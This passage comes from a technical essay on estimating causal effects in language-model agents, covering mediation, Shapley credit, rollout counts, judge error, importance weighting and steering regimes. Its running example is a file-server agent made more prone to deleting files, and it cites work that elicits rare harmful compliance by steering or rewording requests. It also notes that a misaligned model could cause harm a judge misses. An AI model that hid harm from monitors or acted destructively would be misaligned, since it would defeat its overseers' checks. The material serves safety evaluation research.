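In the original run, the retrieval and the tool call are both 1, so y is −0.6. We now redraw the retrieval as 0 or 1 with equal probability and keep the original noise, so the tool call copies the retrieval. The outcome is then 0 or −0.6, averaging −0.3, so the total effect is +0.30. If we hold the tool call at 1, the outcome is −0.8 or −0.6, averaging −0.7, so the direct effect is −0.10. The remainder, 0.30 − (−0.10) = +0.40, is the mediated effect. The two parts add up here because the outcome is a sum with no interaction.

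Researchers often summarise such results as a mediated share, the mediated effect divided by the total, ignoring signs. Here it is 0.40/0.30 = 4/3, so 133 per cent of the effect supposedly runs through the tool call. Whenever the direct effect opposes the total,

mediated share = 1 + |direct effect| / |total effect|,

which is always more than 1. A step that works only through later steps has a share of exactly 1. If we rank steps by this share to find those that act mostly through later steps, a step with a large opposing direct effect will come out above one with no direct effect at all. The share also explodes when the parts nearly cancel. With a direct effect of −0.30 and a mediated effect of +0.31, it is 31, although the total effect is only 0.01.

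Mahale had already committed to ranking steps by mediated share when he noticed the problem, which the statistical literature had described decades earlier. Under his revised rule, a step gets a share only if its direct effect has the same sign as the total effect and is no larger. The researcher reports how many steps get no share. Mahale argues that capping a share of 4/3 at 1 would be worse, because it would make a step with two opposing effects look like a pure mediator. *manymome*, a statistics package for mediation analysis, similarly calculates the proportion only when all the effects have the same sign.

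With real data, it can be hard to tell whether the parts oppose each other. *Intrinsic functional connectivity brain networks mediate effect of age on sociability* reports a mediated share of 1.19 for one brain network, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.12 to 4.28. The direct effect was 0.03 [−0.21, 0.26], so the apparent opposition may be noise. The direct and indirect effects, with their intervals, are more informative than the share.

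### Effects along a single path

So far we have split the patch's effect once, at the point where it leaves the patched position. A researcher may also want to follow the effect along one path through the text. Suppose an early word affects harm both directly and by changing a later word the agent writes. The researcher would then ask how much of the patch's effect passes through the early word but not the later one.

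*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) showed why such questions can be unanswerable. Its example is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics. Pneumonia and antibiotics both affect survival. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if doctors prescribed antibiotics as though the patient had never taken it. The prescription would depend on whether the patient would have had pneumonia without AZT, while survival would depend directly on whether the patient had pneumonia with it. Avin and colleagues call pneumonia a "recanting witness" because, like a witness who changes their story, it must take its value without AZT along one path and its value with AZT along another.

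Nobody can calculate this effect, even with the results of every possible experiment on these variables. It depends on how many patients would get pneumonia whether or not they took AZT, and experiments show only how many get pneumonia with AZT and how many get it without AZT.

Early words create the same problem in a rollout. Suppose the patch acts only by raising the probability of "purge" from 0.2 to 0.7. Later the agent may add the word "force", with probability 0.9 after "purge" and 0.1 after "archive". The agent does harm only if it writes both "purge" and "force". The harm rate is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 without the patch and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 with it, so the total effect is 0.45.

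For the path that leaves out the later word, the agent must choose "force" as if it had written the unpatched word. If the patched and unpatched runs share one random draw, 20 runs in 100 contain "purge" either way, and 18 of these go on to "force". Another 50 contain "purge" only with the patch. There the agent chooses the later word as if it had written "archive", so "force" follows in 5. That makes 23 harmful runs instead of 18, an effect of 0.05. Other ways of pairing the runs give different answers:

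| Relation between the two runs | Total effect | Effect without the later word |
|---|---|---|
| One shared draw | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Separate draws | 0.45 | 0.002 |
| The contrived sampler, under which "purge" never appears in both runs | 0.45 | −0.11 |

All three samplers use the same probabilities, yet they disagree even on whether the path increases or reduces harm.

Rerunning the model solves part of this problem. Avin and colleagues assume that the background noise can't be observed, which is true of patients. But an experimenter with a language model can save the sampler's noise and find the early word both with and without the patch. The experimenter can then let the model generate the later word from the unpatched early word, and put that later word into the patched text. This gives a definite answer, but only for that sampler. The difficulty doesn't arise within a single forward pass,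 because there are no random draws and every activation has one known value under each condition.

For the result to depend on the sampler, the paths must also interact. Avin and colleagues note that linear models are an exception. If "purge" and "force" each added a fixed amount of harm, only the frequency of each word would matter, and all three samplers would give the same result.

Researchers can avoid the problem by splitting the effect only where it leaves the patch. Avin and colleagues prove that, when the sources of noise are independent, every path effect that experiments can determine is equivalent to one defined by such a split. The separation into word and cache is a split of this kind, so its four harm rates are the same for every sampler. Robins and colleagues, who define effects by feasible experiments, find that their approach closely matches the counterfactual one except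 where there is a recanting witness. A million rollouts in each condition would pin down the 0.15 interaction to within about 0.002, but would not determine how to divide it between the word and the cache, because it depends on both jointly.

### Sharing the credit with Shapley values

The number of possible splits grows very quickly with the number of steps. With two intermediate variables, one of which affects the other, Daniel and colleagues count four paths and 24 ways to divide the total effect among those paths. With three such variables there are eight paths, and the same method gives 8! = 40,320 ways.

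One response is to use the Shapley value, which averages over the orders. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a group's winnings among its players. We add the steps one at a time, record how much the outcome changes when each is added, and average each step's changes over every possible order. The values always sum to the total. In the risky-word example, the word gets (0.20 + 0.35)/2 = 0.275 and the cache gets (0.16 + 0.31)/2 = 0.235, which splits the interaction equally between them.

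Shah uses Shapley values to divide blame among the steps of an agent's run. He tested the method on a simulated run that fails only if two steps both go wrong. Both did, and a third step was irrelevant. To measure what a set of steps contributes, he keeps their original actions, redraws the other steps and records how often the run fails. The failure rate is 1 when the two relevant steps keep their original actions and 0.09 when both are redrawn, which implies that a redrawn step goes wrong 30 per cent of the time. The difference, 0.91, is the total that the Shapley values divide among the steps.

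The effects of the steps, tested one at a time, don't add up to that total. If we redraw one step and hold the other at its bad action, the failure rate falls from 1 to 0.3, so each step seems responsible for 0.70 and the two sum to 1.40. If we let the other step vary, holding one step at its bad action raises the failure rate only from 0.09 to 0.30, and the two effects sum to 0.42. The Shapley value averages 0.70 and 0.21 to give each step 0.455. Shah's estimates, from a random sample of orders, were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0 for the irrelevant step.

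This is a fair division, but it doesn't describe a mechanism. Very different runs can produce the same values. Keep the failure rates of 1 and 0.09 at the two ends, and change only how the steps combine:

| How the run fails | Credit per step | Failure rate after redrawing one step |
|---|---|---|
| Only if both steps go wrong | 0.455 | 0.30 |
| Each step adds the same amount of risk | 0.455 | 0.545 |
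| If either step goes wrong | 0.455 | 1.00 |

An engineer with time to fix only one step would prevent most failures in the top row and none in the bottom row, but the Shapley values don't distinguish the two cases. Daniel and colleagues describe a related problem with their own averages over the 24 splits. With one intermediate variable, the averaged effects equal those of a particular randomised experiment. In our example, 0.275 is the effect of changing the word while a coin flip decides whether to alter the cache. Daniel and colleagues know of no such interpretation when there are two or more intermediate variables.

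Shapley values can still help decide which steps to examine first, especially in a long run with too many combinations to test. For the file-server agent, they would be a poor guide to action because they understate how much each fix would reduce harm. Rebuilding the cache would lower harm from 0.69 to 0.38, a reduction of 0.31, but the cache's Shapley value is only 0.235. Restoring the unpatched choice of word would lower harm by 0.35, but the word choice's Shapley value is only 0.275. The company can calculate both the reductions and the Shapley values from the four harm rates, but it couldn't recover the rates from the Shapley values.

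## What limits the estimates: cost, rare paths and unnatural states

In the risky-word example, every harm rate came from a table. With a real agent, the company has to estimate those rates from rollouts, each of which may involve thousands of tokens, several tool calls and a fresh copy of the file server.

### How many rollouts a comparison needs

The simplest estimator runs the agent n times with the patch and n times without it, then subtracts one average outcome from the other. Suppose the company wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two harm rates, p₁ and p₀, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In each arm it needs about

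n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

rollouts. A rise from 47.5 to 52.5 per cent takes about 1,600 per arm, and half that rise takes four times as many. The patch in the risky-word example, which raises harm from 18 to 69 per cent, would show up in about a dozen. But to detect a patch that doubles the risk of a disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the company would need about 235,000 rollouts per arm. Sharing the sampling noise between the arms can reduce these numbers, mainly for outcomes soon after the patch.

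The formula assumes that rollouts are independent, but they are not if many come from the same prompt. Suppose the company runs 32 prompts 50 times each in both arms, and the patch's true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A calculation that ignores the prompts gives a standard error of 1.8 points, but the correct figure for new prompts is 3.2. More rollouts on the same 32 prompts cannot reduce it below 2.7, whereas running 1,600 different prompts once per arm would give 1.8. The analyst can get a valid interval by calculating the effect for each prompt and basing the standard error on the spread of those effects.

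The probability of a harmful response can vary greatly between prompts. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimated how often models comply with harmful requests. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated probability of complying of about 1 in 8 million. Another model then reworded the request 25 times, and the worst rewording had a probability of 0.28.

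When a run has several interventions, its decisions also share one outcome. Sawarni and colleagues therefore sum the contributions of all decisions in a run before calculating the standard error, and treat the runs as independent. If several runs share a task, an analyst who wants to generalise to new tasks would also have to group the runs by task.

### Judges and unfinished runs

Researchers often use another language model to classify outcomes as harmful or harmless. If, in both arms, this judge flags 90 per cent of harmful rollouts and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones, a true difference of 5 percentage points appears as 4, and the company needs about 2,500 rollouts per arm instead of 1,600.

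The problem is worse if the patch changes the judge's error rate, for example by making the agent's writing more dramatic. Suppose harm stays at 50 per cent in both arms, but the patch raises the share of harmless rollouts that the judge flags from 10 to 15 per cent. The patch then seems to add 2.5 points of harm, and running more rollouts reduces the random error but not this bias. When harm is rare, most flags can be false even if the judge is very accurate. If 1 rollout in 10,000 is harmful and the judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless ones, about ten out of eleven flags are false. Angell and colleagues also point out that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that a judge fails to detect. People can estimate the judge's error rates by checking a random sample of rollouts from each arm without knowing which arm each came from.

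Unfinished runs cause a different problem. Suppose the patch makes the agent write longer plans, so more of its runs hit the token limit:

| Out of 100 runs | Harmful | Harmless | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Unpatched | 30 | 65 | 5 |

If the analyst drops the unfinished runs, the harm rate is 37.5 per cent with the patch and 31.6 per cent without it, so the patch seems dangerous. But the patch affects which runs finish, so the two rates come from differently selected runs. If the deployed agent has the same limit and stops there without deleting anything, the unfinished runs are harmless and the total effect is zero. If the deployed agent has no limit, the effect could be anywhere from −5 to +20 points, depending on how the unfinished runs would have ended. Sawarni and colleagues avoid this problem in ImpossibleBench by scoring every run 1 if a violation is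 detected and 0 otherwise, including when the agent runs out of attempts.

### Reweighting existing rollouts

A company that already has thousands of unpatched rollouts can sometimes estimate a patch's effect without generating any new text. Importance weighting counts an old rollout more heavily if the patched model would have been more likely to write it. The weight is

w = Πₜ p₁(xₜ) / p₀(xₜ),

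where p₁(xₜ) and p₀(xₜ) are the probabilities of the token at step t, given everything before it, with and without the patch. The average of wY over the unpatched rollouts then estimates E[Y(1)]. The tools' behaviour doesn't enter the weight, because a tool responds to a given call in the same way whichever model made it.

One patched forward pass over a saved transcript gives every p₁ exactly. That pass must keep the patched cache, because the altered cache changes the probabilities of later tokens. In the risky-word example, the weight for the word alone is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5 if the risky word is present and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 if it is absent. An analyst who used only these weights would get

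0.2 × 3.5 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.38,

which is the harm rate when the patch changes only the word. The other 0.31 comes from the ratios for later tokens.

Weighting also fails if the patched model can generate text that the original sampler could not. Many samplers discard unlikely tokens, so a word that the patch makes common might never appear in the old rollouts.

Even when every text is possible, a few rollouts can carry nearly all the weight. If many tokens each contribute a little to log w, it is roughly normally distributed with variance 2D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the unpatched and patched distributions over whole rollouts. The effective sample size is then about e^(−2D) times the number of rollouts.

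If D is 0.5 nats, this share is e⁻¹, or 37 per cent, so 1,000 old rollouts are equivalent to about 370 new ones. A patch that causes a divergence of 0.02 nats at each token, about the difference between a 50:50 choice and a 60:40 one, reaches a total of 10 nats over 500 tokens. The share is then e⁻²⁰, or two parts in a billion, so the company would need about half a billion old rollouts to match one new rollout. Importance weighting is therefore practical for weak or brief patches and short continuations, but rarely for steering at every token of a long answer.

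### Finding rare harms

Angell and colleagues use the same weights in the opposite direction. To estimate how often an ordinary model gives harmful replies, they sample from a steered version that gives them more often, then reweight the samples to match the ordinary model's probabilities.

Ordinary sampling can easily miss rare harmful replies. On 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 per cent when it answered each once by greedy decoding, but 74 per cent got at least one harmful reply when 10,000 replies were sampled for each. Steering the model and weighting the samples made it possible to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and generally took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. The plain-sampling estimates used as the standard for comparison are also imprecise for rare events. For example, ten harmful replies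 in 10,000 leave an interval of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent.

Stronger steering produces more harmful replies but also widens the mismatch between the steered and ordinary models. Angell and colleagues limit this mismatch by mixing the two models' token probabilities and by steering only the first part of the reply. Once steering stops, the ratios are all 1, provided that the ordinary model uses a cache computed without steering. They tested single replies from models that do not reason first. They suggest extending the method to conversations, but the ratios would then multiply across turns, making the weights more uneven.

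Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate rare-event probabilities without a second model. They note that an event with a probability near 1 in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples to estimate. Their method starts many rollouts, pauses them at intervals and groups them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, based partly on the model's internal activations. It then copies rollouts in sparse groups and discards some in crowded ones, adjusting the rollouts' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

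For example, suppose 4 of 100 unfinished rollouts look risky. The method could run 50 continuations from the risky ones and 50 from the others, giving each risky continuation a weight of 0.04/50 = 0.0008 and each of the others 0.96/50 = 0.0192. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished rollouts in which it occurred. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the rollouts are grouped, although poor grouping makes it less precise. Researchers can also redefine the event afterwards without new sampling.

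To measure a patch's effect on a rare harm, the company could run this procedure once with the patch and once without. Each copy of a patched rollout would have to keep the altered cache, and each copy of an agent would need its own files. The 50 risky rollouts would come from at most four originals, so the company should repeat the whole procedure several times to see how much the estimate varies.

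### What doubly robust estimators can rescue

A doubly robust estimator combines weights with a model that predicts the outcome. Let m be the predicted probability of harm in a patched rollout, given whether the risky word is present. The estimate is

0.7 × m(present) + 0.3 × m(absent) + average of w(Y − m).

The first two terms are the prediction, averaged over the words that the patched agent would write. The last term corrects this average using the weighted errors in the old rollouts. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.2. The prediction alone gives 0.62. The correction averages 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.8) = 0.07, which brings the estimate to the true value of 0.69. Better predictions also make the estimate less noisy, because the weights multiply smaller errors.

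In the standard setting, a doubly robust estimator is right on average if either the predictions or the weights are right. Sawarni and colleagues use a formula of this type for the blip with randomized continuation. They know its weights exactly, and no weight exceeds 2 because each blip involves a single coin flip. For a whole policy, a run's weight would double with every coin flip that matched the policy and fall to zero at the first mismatch, so they use g-estimation for policies instead.

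Doubly robust estimators can't correct for weights that have collapsed. With a divergence of 10 nats, half of the weights would be below 0.00005. The weights should average 1, but in a sample of 1,000 rollouts they would typically average about 0.1 or less, because the sample would miss the rare rollouts with huge weights. It would also miss most of the correction, so the estimate would be little more than the model's prediction. An average weight far below 1 is a useful warning sign of this problem.

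Accurate predictions also can't always make up for wrong weights. Suppose the analyst predicts the patched harm rates perfectly, as 0.9 and 0.2, but calculates the weights from the word alone. The old rollouts have harm rates of 0.5 and 0.1, so the correction is 0.7 × (0.5 − 0.9) + 0.3 × (0.1 − 0.2) = −0.31, which lowers a correct prediction of 0.69 to 0.38. The usual guarantee fails because the old outcomes come from an unaltered cache, and these weights don't account for that difference.

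### Gradients and changes of token

Gradients can be far cheaper than rollouts because they estimate the effects of many possible patches from a few passes through the model. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, estimate how adding a small vector v to one activation changes the probability of words associated with a concept, summed over the current and later positions:

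effect ≈ Σₜ rᵀ Fₜ Jₜ v.

Here Jₜv is the change in the logits at position t, Fₜ converts it into a change in probabilities, and r selects the words associated with the concept. The effect at each position is the product of three factors: how strongly the push moves the logits, how much room the context leaves for the concept's words, and how well the push is aimed at those words. Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, a low value of the first factor reduced the effect by 84 per cent and a low value of the second by 95 per cent. A badly aimed push could suppress the concept.

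A related formula closely predicted how far a push would shift the token probabilities up to 16 positions later. Shafran and Geva also used their estimates during free generation, steering the quarter of positions with the highest predicted effect on the next token at each decoding step. In 19 of 20 combinations of model and layer, this balanced concept and fluency better than steering random positions, with scores 44 per cent higher on average.

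To calculate effects at later positions, however, they hold the intermediate tokens fixed. The shifts they measured fade over a few positions, but that result applies only when the text stays the same. When He and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B at the first decoding step, its most likely first word became "Let" and a written solution often followed. A gradient computed along the original short answer would capture the higher probability of "Let" but not the solution that follows it.

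To see what is missing, suppose the patch in the risky-word example has an adjustable strength from 0 to 1, and the word's probability and the harm rates change in proportion to it. At zero strength, the slope with the word held fixed is 0.16 (the natural direct effect). Letting the word change adds 0.20, for a total slope of 0.36. The full patch has a larger effect, 0.51, because the slope at zero leaves out the interaction.

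A researcher can account for the change of word by multiplying each rollout's outcome by the gradient of the log probability of its text. This is importance weighting in the limit of a very weak patch, and it again requires many rollouts. With greedy decoding, the slope doesn't help because the choice of word changes abruptly. If "purge" and "archive" are the only options, the agent writes "archive" until the patch reaches 60 per cent strength, then switches to "purge".

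*Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) derives per-step estimates for diffusion language models, which start from masked or scrambled text and refine all positions together over many steps. For steering strength αₜ at step t, it approximates the gain in the desired attribute as sₜαₜ and the divergence from the unsteered model as ½cₜαₜ². These divergences add up over the steps, as the per-token divergences did above. The best schedule makes αₜ proportional to sₜ/cₜ.

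For example, if two steps have the same cₜ but gains of 1 and 0.2 per unit of steering, the best schedule produces a 20 per cent larger total gain than uniform steering for the same total divergence. Neither sₜ nor cₜ can be observed directly, so Zhou and colleagues steer most at the steps where features related to the attribute normally grow fastest. In one model, features for a text's topic reached half of their growth within the first 2 per cent of the process, while those for sentiment took 23 per cent. The analysis also assumes that the gain at one step doesn't depend on steering at the others, which may not hold if early steering changes what the model later writes.

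### States that no input produces

Even a perfectly precise estimate may reveal little about how the model normally works. A patch can create activations that no prompt would produce, and the model may respond to them in ways it otherwise never would. This is a problem for a researcher who wants to infer from the patch's effect what the unpatched model does, but not for a company that will deploy the patch, because the deployed model will enter the same unnatural states.

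Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared steering vectors with natural changes in activations. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, followed by a new word. A second version of the prompt shuffled the answers among the examples. The difference between the activations for the two prompts at the final token shows how much the correct examples naturally change the model's state. Starting from the shuffled prompt, the researchers tried several ways to restore the correct behaviour. They scored each by how far it shifted the model towards the right answer, with 1 for copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one:

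| Intervention at the final token | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's activation, one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steering vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steering vector at working strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At the strengths where steering worked, the vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, vectors of the same length built from other tasks or from the prompts themselves worked at least as well as the intended vector, while in Llama they had little effect or a negative one. Effective steering therefore did not recreate the state that the correct examples produce at that layer. These ratios may not be typical, because Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer in each model and chose settings where steering worked well.

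A small patch can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* that patching along one direction can activate a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could change the output but normally doesn't. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for prompt A and −1 for prompt B, but no later layer reads it. The second could change the answer but is 0 for both prompts. If we patch prompt B along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 so that its activation matches prompt A's in that direction, the activation changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The second entry is now 1, a value it has for neither prompt without the patch, and the answer changes. The model uses neither entry to distinguish A from B, but this result could easily be mistaken for evidence that it uses the diagonal direction.

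Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. They used an optimiser to find a direction that seemed to carry the order of the names, once in an MLP layer and once in the residual stream, and then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights ignore:

| What they patched | Fall in preference for the original answer | Answers flipped |
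|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, ignored part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on part of the MLP activation had a large effect, although intervening on the whole activation had almost none. Most of the large effect disappeared after removing the component that should not matter. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test.

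*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that unnatural activations can also be harmless, so finding one doesn't by itself invalidate a result. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations by their Mahalanobis distance from natural ones, which measures distance relative to how much activations usually vary in each direction. Its default cut-off of 2 is too low for activations with many dimensions. If natural activations are normally distributed in 4,096 dimensions, their typical distance is about √4096 = 64. Setting the cut-off from natural activations held out when fitting the distribution would be safer.

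Researchers can also try to keep patched activations within their natural range. If a model represents the days of the week around a circle, a straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts through the middle, where no day lies. The method in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) would follow the circle instead.

A stronger test is whether later steps use the patched value as they would a natural one. Shih and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to apply a series of moves and write down the state after each. They then changed the internal representation of part of a written state, leaving the token unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80 and 91 per cent of the time, compared with about 2 per cent for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the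 result changed to match. In one version, they also let the model write its own trace, and it followed the altered state about 86 per cent of the time at each of the next three steps.

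## Which effect to measure when steering

The company has a vector that makes its file-server agent more cautious. It could apply the vector at every token, at the first few tokens only, or whenever the agent is about to delete something. Each option is a regime, and the effect to measure depends on what the company wants to know:

| Question | Effect to measure |
|---|---|
| Does this way of steering work better than another? | Difference in average outcome between two whole regimes |
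| Is it worth steering now, in this run? | Blip effect at this point, given the rule for later points |
| What does the steering cost? | The same two effects, with accuracy or fluency as the outcome |

A deployed agent writes its own later text, so a direct effect is the right measure for these questions only if something outside the model fixes that text, as the company's filter did. Comparing steering with never steering shows whether the vector has any effect, but a company that could instead add an instruction to the prompt needs to know whether steering works better than the instruction.

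### Steering one token or every token

In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu compared steering at every generated token with Prefix Steering, which starts at the last token of the prompt and stops after one or five tokens. They used two Qwen3 models (1.7 and 14 billion parameters) and two OLMo 3 models (7 and 32 billion). Three of their five tasks were to make the model refuse harmful requests, respond positively, and respond politely. The other two were to control how the model presented its final answer to a mathematics problem.

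Control was measured as the share of responses that a judge model found to have the target property, and capability as accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on the mathematics problems themselves. These measures are all averages over freely generated text, so the differences between regimes are total effects.

Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the control of full steering and reduced capability less, though full steering gave the strongest control in some settings. When the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model received harmful requests, steering beyond a short prefix brought a modest gain in control and a larger loss in accuracy. A plain instruction in the prompt also worked well for sentiment, politeness and one of the two answer formats, but steering worked better for safety and the other format.

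The formatting tasks show that a brief intervention can have a lasting effect. The steering vector was the difference between average activations with and without an instruction about the format. The researchers applied it at the start, let the model write up to 4,096 tokens, and checked whether the last line gave the answer in a box or in plain text. Prefix Steering still affected the last line, even though the model had reasoned through the whole problem first. Prompting was weaker for plain text, perhaps because these models tend to box their answers and the instruction has to overcome that tendency.

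Zhu and Zhu do not establish how the effect persists. A company choosing between regimes can mostly ignore this, but it matters if a server discards an agent's cache during a long pause and later rebuilds it from the text without steering. Any part of the effect that the cache carried will then disappear.

The search for the best strength was also coarse. For the simpler of their two steering methods, Zhu and Zhu tried four strengths, each ten times the one before. For each duration, they picked the strength that gave the most control while keeping at least 80 per cent of the unsteered model's capability. The best strength for short or full steering may lie between two of these values, so part of the gap between short and full steering could come from the wide spacing of the strengths tested.

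### The same strength is not the same dose

How hard a researcher can push depends on which positions they steer. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, looked for the strength at which most outputs became incoherent:

| Steered positions | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
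| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All prompt and output tokens | 3 | 3 |

In both models, steering could be at least ten times as strong at the last prompt token as across the whole prompt before the output broke down. A researcher who compared the two at a strength of 20 would find that steering the last token worked and steering the whole prompt produced nonsense, and might wrongly attribute the difference to the choice of positions.

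The number of steered positions can't be the whole explanation, because the limit was the same for steering only the last prompt token as for steering every output token. But the outputs stopped at 32 tokens, so the effects of repeated steering had little time to build up. In an answer of several thousand tokens, the limit for steering every output token could be much lower. The figures are also rough, since Gao and colleagues used them only to set the range of strengths for other experiments.

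Zhu and Zhu derived an exchange rate between strength and number of positions. If a later token gives attention weight aᵢ to each steered position, and steering adds λ times the vector at each of them, then steering position j alone needs a strength of

β = λ × (Σᵢ aᵢ) / aⱼ.

If five positions receive equal attention, for example, a push at only one of them must be five times as strong to match the effect of full steering on one attention head's output. This assumes that the text is held fixed and that steering doesn't change the attention weights. The two regimes may still produce different answers, and a perfect match might reproduce the damage of full steering along with its benefits. A fair comparison therefore lets each regime use its own best strength, or shows control against capability over a range of strengths, as Zhu and Zhu also did for one model.

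### Letting the strength fade

A constant push can trap a model in repetition. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, steered Gemma 2 models with a single feature related to reasoning, and at high constant strength the output became "Since Since Since". He then made the strength at step t decay as

αₜ = α / (1 + ωt)ᵏ.

With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the strength is 400 at the first token, 119 at the second, 50 at the third and about 3 at the ninth. This is close to steering a short prefix, except that the steering fades out gradually.

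Xie also compared steering with simply adding a word that starts the model reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Gemma 2 9B on two sets of arithmetic word problems, counting an answer as correct if the right number appears anywhere in the output:

| | GSM8K | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Neither steering nor added word | 22.4 | 64.7 |
| Steering with a difference of average activations | 58.7 | 56.0 |
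| Adding the word "First" | 58.2 | 57.4 |
| Steering with the single feature | 52.2 | 70.8 |
| Adding the word "to" | 51.6 | 68.3 |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 69.7 | 80.6 |

Steering with the difference vector consistently made the model begin with "First", and accuracy was within 1.5 points of that from adding the word to the prompt, even on SVAMP, where both lowered accuracy. Steering with the feature likewise gave results similar to adding "to". Much of the effect may therefore come from changing the first word, as may also be true of the single-step steering that made Llama begin with "Let", although similar averages don't prove a shared mechanism. On GSM8K, an operator would do much better with the steering regimes than with no intervention, but hardly better than with a one-word change to the prompt, which needs no access to activations.

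Gradually reducing the steering strength doesn't clearly work better than steering a short prefix and then stopping. Zhu and Zhu compared short prefixes with linear decay, exponential decay and two rules that adjust the strength to the model's current state. Some of these gave more control, but none consistently improved both control and capability.

### One edit to the cache

Belitsky and colleagues argue that editing the cache only once avoids compounding. With repeated steering, each intervention acts on a state that earlier interventions have changed, both in lower layers and at earlier tokens, so small changes can build into "oversteering". Because the prompt's stored keys and values stay fixed, they can edit every layer at once without one edit affecting the next.

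A single edit avoids repeated steering, but it still affects later tokens through both the cache and the text. Finding out whether it causes less disruption than repeated steering requires measuring the total effects of both.

With greedy decoding, cache steering was more accurate than activation steering in 19 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark, more accurate than the unsteered model in 20, and more accurate than a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning in 13. When the models sampled their answers instead, cache steering was more accurate than the unsteered model in only 14 of the 24. On GSM8K, it lowered accuracy in five of six models, each time by less than one percentage point. An operator whose agent samples its tokens should therefore measure the effect with sampling on.

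### Spending a budget of steered tokens

A dynamic regime can use a rule to select which tokens to steer as generation proceeds. Eshraghi and colleagues compared several such rules, or gates, that differed only in which tokens they selected. They held the vector, layer, strength and share of steered tokens constant.

Their memoryless gate steers a token if its hidden state points too little in the desired direction. The threshold is set so that the gate fires on the intended share of tokens. The feedback controller also takes the recent past into account. At each token, it computes the shortfall eₜ between the alignment it aims for and the current one, and a running average ēₜ over roughly the last five tokens. It then steers with probability

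pₜ = p₀ + 1.0 × eₜ + 0.2 × ēₜ,

cut off at 0 and 1. A brief dip raises this probability for a moment, while a long drift keeps it high.

The researchers adjusted p₀ and the thresholds on separate prompts with steering switched on. Steering changes the alignment that the gates read, so a gate tuned on unsteered text would fire too rarely. On the test prompts, the share of steered tokens stayed within four percentage points of the target.

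At matched budgets, the two alignment-based gates changed behaviour more than the other gates for both models and all three targets (less toxicity, more fear, more sadness). On the two emotions, the controller achieved 89 to 92 per cent of the full-steering effect with about half the tokens. The advantage faded as the budget grew.

The choice of tokens also affected quality. Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it followed ordinary instructions, and asked a judge model to compare each response with the unsteered one. Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to a language model, and lower values usually mean more fluent text:

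| Steered tokens | Judge prefers steered response | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.0 |
| Random half | 50.1% | 30.2 |
| Half, chosen by the memoryless gate | 57.1% | 24.5 |
| Half, chosen by the controller | 56.2% | 23.9 |
| All | 43.2% | 41.2 |

The differences between the two alignment-based gates are within the noise, but both did clearly better than random steering at the same budget. Interventions with the same budget can therefore have different downsides.

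Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that their controller is stable, meaning that its average error settles down instead of oscillating or growing. The proof assumes a linear response to steering and a probability that never reaches 0 or 1. The second assumption looks doubtful for the settings they used. Alignment is measured in standard deviations, and a difference of one standard deviation between two tokens moves the steering probability by 100 percentage points. If alignment is roughly normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38 per cent of tokens can have a probability strictly between 0 and 1. For the rest, the controller acts like a simple threshold. This problem with the proof doesn't affect the measured results, which compare whole regimes and need no model of how steering works.

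### Reading random gating as an experiment

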